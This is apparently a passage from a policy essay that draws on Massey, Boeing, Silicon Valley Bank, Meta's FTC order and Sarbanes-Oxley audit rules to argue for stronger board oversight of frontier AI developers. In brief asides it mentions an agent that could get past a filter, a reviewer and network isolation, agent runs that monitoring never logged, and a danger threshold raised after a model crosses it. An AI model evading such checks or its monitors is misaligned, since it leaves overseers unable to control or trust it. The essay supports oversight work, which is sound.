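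Massey started a programme to find and remove hazards. But the board left Don Blankenship, the chief executive, in charge, even though he decided large and small questions about how individual mines complied with the rules. In 2005 he had told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". He listed building overcasts, which help ventilate a mine, among the work to ignore. Days later he wrote that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. The lead independent director, Bobby Inman, shared Blankenship's view that the federal regulator favoured the unions and singled out Massey's non-union mines.

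On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators appointed by the state's governor blamed poor ventilation, too little of the crushed limestone that stops coal dust from igniting, and badly maintained water sprays. Of the 1,803 dust samples taken from the mine after the explosion, 79% failed federal standards.

Outside inspectors had visited often. The Governor's Independent Investigation Panel (2011) counted at least 85 days of visits by state inspectors between January 2009 and the explosion. They recorded more than 330 violations, and the penalties came to $154,600, or less than $500 per violation. The panel thought the federal regulator's ultimate failure was not recognizing that the many separate faults together meant the mine could explode. The regulator's inspectors still took notes by hand and had no easy way to search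 a mine's history. An auditor of AI systems could fail in the same way by rating a weak filter, a slow reviewer and an unsealed network as three medium findings, when one agent could get past all three.

Shareholders sued the directors again. Strine thought their claims would probably survive an early attempt to dismiss them, because directors of a repeat offender can't rely on "the appearance of compliance motion". He didn't decide whether the directors were liable, and no court ever did. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017) explains that the shareholders lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, bought the company in 2011. Blankenship left at the end of 2010. A jury later convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety standards, and he spent a year in prison.

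### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Boeing had no board committee for aircraft safety when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the duty of oversight from *Caremark* and *Marchand* and let shareholders pursue most of their claims against the directors. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the shareholders' detailed allegations were true. They alleged that the board had not given any committee specific responsibility for aircraft safety or made safety a regular item at meetings. The directors did not discuss the first crash together until an optional conference call 25 days later.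 The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes two separate failings in the claims the judge allowed: the board had set up no safety oversight before the first crash, and it ignored warning signs between the two crashes.

The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, chaired by a retired admiral. The company also set up a central safety organisation and a channel for employees to report concerns. These changes were improvements because someone on the board now had a duty to ask about safety, and someone in management had to answer.

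On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX minutes after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing could find no record of who had done this. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

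The public doesn't know what the committee had heard about missing factory records. One accident doesn't show that the committee achieved nothing, since nobody can count the defects it may have prevented. But the accident does show how far directors are from the work they oversee. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress required after the crashes reported a "disconnect" on safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees. Even a well-informed committee would have struggled to learn about work that nobody had recorded. An AI company could have the same problem with an agent run that its monitoring software never logged.

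The American aviation regulator, not the committee, imposed the most painful consequence on Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped the company from increasing production of the 737 MAX, a limit that directly affected revenue and that management could not overrule.

### Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee

Federal rules require the largest American banks to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. Silicon Valley Bank had such a committee. By the bank's account, the committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before.

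The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money if they became worried. For about eight months that year, the bank also had no chief risk officer to tell the committee how serious the problem was.

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators closed it the next day. In a review of its own supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the bank's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". Senior executives had failed to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risks, and the board had failed to hold them accountable. The Federal Reserve also found that management had not given the full board adequate information. When the bank's models showed too much risk, executives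 changed the models' assumptions and left most of the risk in place.

A developer might be tempted to do something similar by raising a danger threshold just after a model has crossed it. The new threshold could be more accurate, but a committee can still insist that the directors hear the reason before anyone changes a test or threshold after a bad result.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had noticed many of its problems. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). In 2022, examiners had criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and the internal audit team. But the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix what they found. The warnings were confidential,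 so investors and depositors could not pressure the bank either.

The number of overdue repairs would have been a much better measure of what the committee achieved than its 18 meetings in a year, which clearly show that it was working hard. In January 2025, the government agency that insures bank deposits sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors over the losses.

### Facebook's privacy committee

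Meta, formerly Facebook, is the closest precedent for the Accord, which it has also signed. It is a technology company whose founder controls most of the votes, and a regulator has required it to have both an independent board committee and an outside assessor.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, first imposed an order on Facebook in 2012 for misleading users about privacy. The FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* summarises the order's terms, which included a privacy programme and regular assessments by an independent outsider. The accounting firm PwC did these assessments and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users without their consent, but PwC's assessment missed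 this.

In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a much stricter order, which took effect the next year. The order created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. Independent directors nominate its members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and he could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can reject or remove the assessor. The company must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it.

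The committee's discussions are private, but the FTC received the assessor's findings. In May 2023, the FTC said the assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses that were broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public. It also alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented how much user data some app developers could see.

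The FTC proposed a new remedy that would bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The objection has some merit, and giving that power to the board committee instead would avoid the problem. Courthouse News reports that the commissioners voted 3–0 to start the proceedings, although Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya published a statement with reservations.

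Meta (2024) replied that it had addressed all of the assessor's findings from 2021, and argued that the 2023 assessment had affirmed the programme's original design and continued growth. The dispute appears unresolved. The FTC's docket (2025) listed filings up to spring 2024, and there is no public sign of a final decision since then.

The allegations are only one side's account until somebody rules on them. Both sides could be partly right, because a thorough first assessment of a new programme should find gaps, and a company can repair them later. The contrast with PwC's clean report is still encouraging, because the assessor reported more problems when the order required it to collect its own evidence and answer partly to a regulator. The Accord, however, gives no regulator a right to read the auditor's report.

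### What a financial audit committee rests on

Supporters of the Accord can point out that audit committees do similar work at thousands of listed companies, mostly without scandal. The committees can do it partly because the law helps them a great deal. A software company might want to count a $50 million sale in December, for example, although the customer can cancel until March.

Accounting standards determine when a company may count a sale as revenue. An independent body writes them and every listed American company has to follow them, so the finance director can't invent a more generous rule, and the auditor and the committee can consult the same rules.

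The company also needs a control to catch such cases, for example a rule that an accountant reads every large contract before anyone records the sale. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management must assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor also tests them and gives its own opinion. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch a serious error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness" and must publicly disclose it.

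The chief executive and the chief financial officer then sign a statement that, as far as they know, the accounts are not misleading. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud involving managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. This makes it harder for an executive to claim that somebody else was responsible for the December sale.

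The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, supervises the auditor. It annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits and read the working papers. If the auditor accepted the December sale without reading the contract, the inspectors might find out, and the Oversight Board might fine the firm.

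Finally, the company publishes its accounts. An investor who notices that reported sales are growing much faster than cash receipts can make money by betting against the shares. Journalists can also question opaque accounts, as *Fortune* did with Enron's nine months before the bankruptcy. If the numbers are false, the Securities and Exchange Commission can fine the company, prosecutors can charge its executives, and shareholders can sue.

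An audit committee rarely has to establish the facts itself. It mostly has to notice when somebody else has raised a doubt and make sure management responds. Enron's committee failed even at that, although it had accounting standards, published accounts and an outside auditor. It did not yet have the safeguards introduced by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which included section 404's control tests, personal certification by executives and a government-backed inspector of auditors.

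### Whether the 2002 rules improved reporting

Researchers have had trouble measuring the 2002 Act's effect because most of it applied to every listed company at about the same time. Some have got around this by using differences in who had to comply.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) compares small companies that had to assess their controls with those that were at first exempt because they had less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that their managers were exaggerating less. They also paid much higher audit fees, and the rule reduced the market value of small companies overall.

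In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (2008), Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that companies with weak controls had less reliable accounts. Accounts became more reliable at companies whose auditors confirmed that the weaknesses were fixed. This is some of the best evidence for tracking each audit finding until the fix has been tested, although better management could have caused both the fixes and the more reliable accounts.

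Inspecting auditors seems to improve audits as well. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to report material weaknesses and to warn that a client might not survive, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The threat of inspection apparently made auditors more willing to report problems, but nobody inspects the auditors of AI developers in this way.

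However, the rules have not made companies reliably report their own weaknesses. Sarah Rice and David Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) examines companies that later had to correct their accounts because of faulty controls. Only a minority had disclosed those faults while the accounts were wrong, and most of the others had reported that their controls were effective. This happened despite the threat of prison, a common standard and auditors who are themselves inspected, so an AI company's statement that its safeguards are effective deserves a good deal of caution.

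The costs are substantial, especially for small companies, because part of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. A 2009 SEC survey found that companies whose auditors also tested their controls spent an average of $2.9 million a year on complying with section 404 before regulators simplified the rules in 2007, and $2.3 million a year afterwards. *SOX after Ten Years* (John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that the quality of financial reporting had probably improved, but that nobody could say with confidence whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

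Cost is a much weaker objection for a frontier AI developer. Even ten times the average cost of complying with section 404 would be about 0.05% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A small start-up might struggle to pay that amount, which is a good reason to apply such rules only to the largest developers.

### What strong risk managers add

Financial reporting rules deal with whether a company tells the truth about its past. A safety committee also has to judge dangers that have not yet caused harm, so banks' risk management is in some ways a closer comparison.

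*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored about 70 large American banking companies on the strength and independence of their risk management between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people, and had high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee had experienced members and met often.

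Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, smaller extreme losses and better share performance during it. Cautious banks may simply choose strong risk managers. The researchers tried to account for this, but a study of this kind cannot rule it out.

The result complicates the earlier finding that banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk. Directors' financial knowledge may make a bank more confident in taking risks, while a powerful executive whose job is to limit risk may restrain it. For an AI company, this suggests the committee should consider the head of safety's rank, pay and access, as well as who sits on the committee. If the head of safety earns far less than the head of products and can't reach the chief executive, the committee will probably hear about disputes only after the product side has won them.

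### Which supports AI companies have now

The table compares the help available to committees in four fields. The AI entries describe large developers in the United States in December 2026.

| Support | Financial reporting | Banking | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Yes: accounting standards | Yes: capital and liquidity rules | Yes: airworthiness rules | No: each developer writes its own safety framework |
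| Outside tests of controls | Yes: annual audits, which cover controls at larger companies | Yes: government examiners and auditors | Yes: FAA inspections, though manufacturers' employees do much of the checking for it | Promised: the Accord calls for an outside auditor, and Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Personal certification by executives | Yes: chief executive and chief financial officer | Partly: they certify the accounts but not the bank's safety | Partly: authorised staff sign for work and aircraft | No |
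| Oversight of those who check | Yes: inspectors review audit firms' work | Partly: official watchdogs review supervisors after costly failures | Yes: the FAA supervises employees who act for it | No |
| Published results | Yes: accounts and material weaknesses | Partly: accounts are public but supervisors' warnings are secret | Partly: accident reports are public but most inspections are not | Partly: developers publish frameworks and some test results, but the Accord requires no audit report |
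| Penalties | Yes: fines and prison | Yes: fines, bans and closure | Yes: fines, grounding and limits on production | Partly: California can fine developers for breaking their frameworks, but the Accord has no penalties |
| Independent investigation of failures | Partly: the SEC investigates suspected fraud | Partly: the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank | Yes: the National Transportation Safety Board | No: METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms agreed with OpenAI |

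AI developers have none of these supports in full. Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing had most of them and still failed, so adding them all would not make a safety committee reliable. It would give directors more ways to find out that something was wrong and make them less dependent on management's account.

Air accident investigation is probably the most useful practice for the AI industry to copy. The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't regulate airlines or manufacturers, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises Boeing. It publishes its conclusions and can demand records, a power that METR lacked at OpenAI.

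Some of the missing supports need action by governments or cooperation between competitors. A company can't create a common standard alone, and it shouldn't supervise its own auditor. But it could start personal certification next month. Every quarter, the chief executive and the head of safety would sign a statement that the company had followed its safety framework, except in the cases they list, and that they had told the committee and its auditors about every serious incident they knew of. Before signing, a careful executive would probably ask each team leader to sign a similar statement, as many finance directors do. Any team leader who knew the statement was false would then have to decide whether to sign it.

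Zuckerberg already signs such statements about privacy because the FTC's order requires it. A voluntary version for safety would carry no special criminal penalty, but the committee could write into executives' contracts that they lose their bonus or their job if they knowingly make a false statement.
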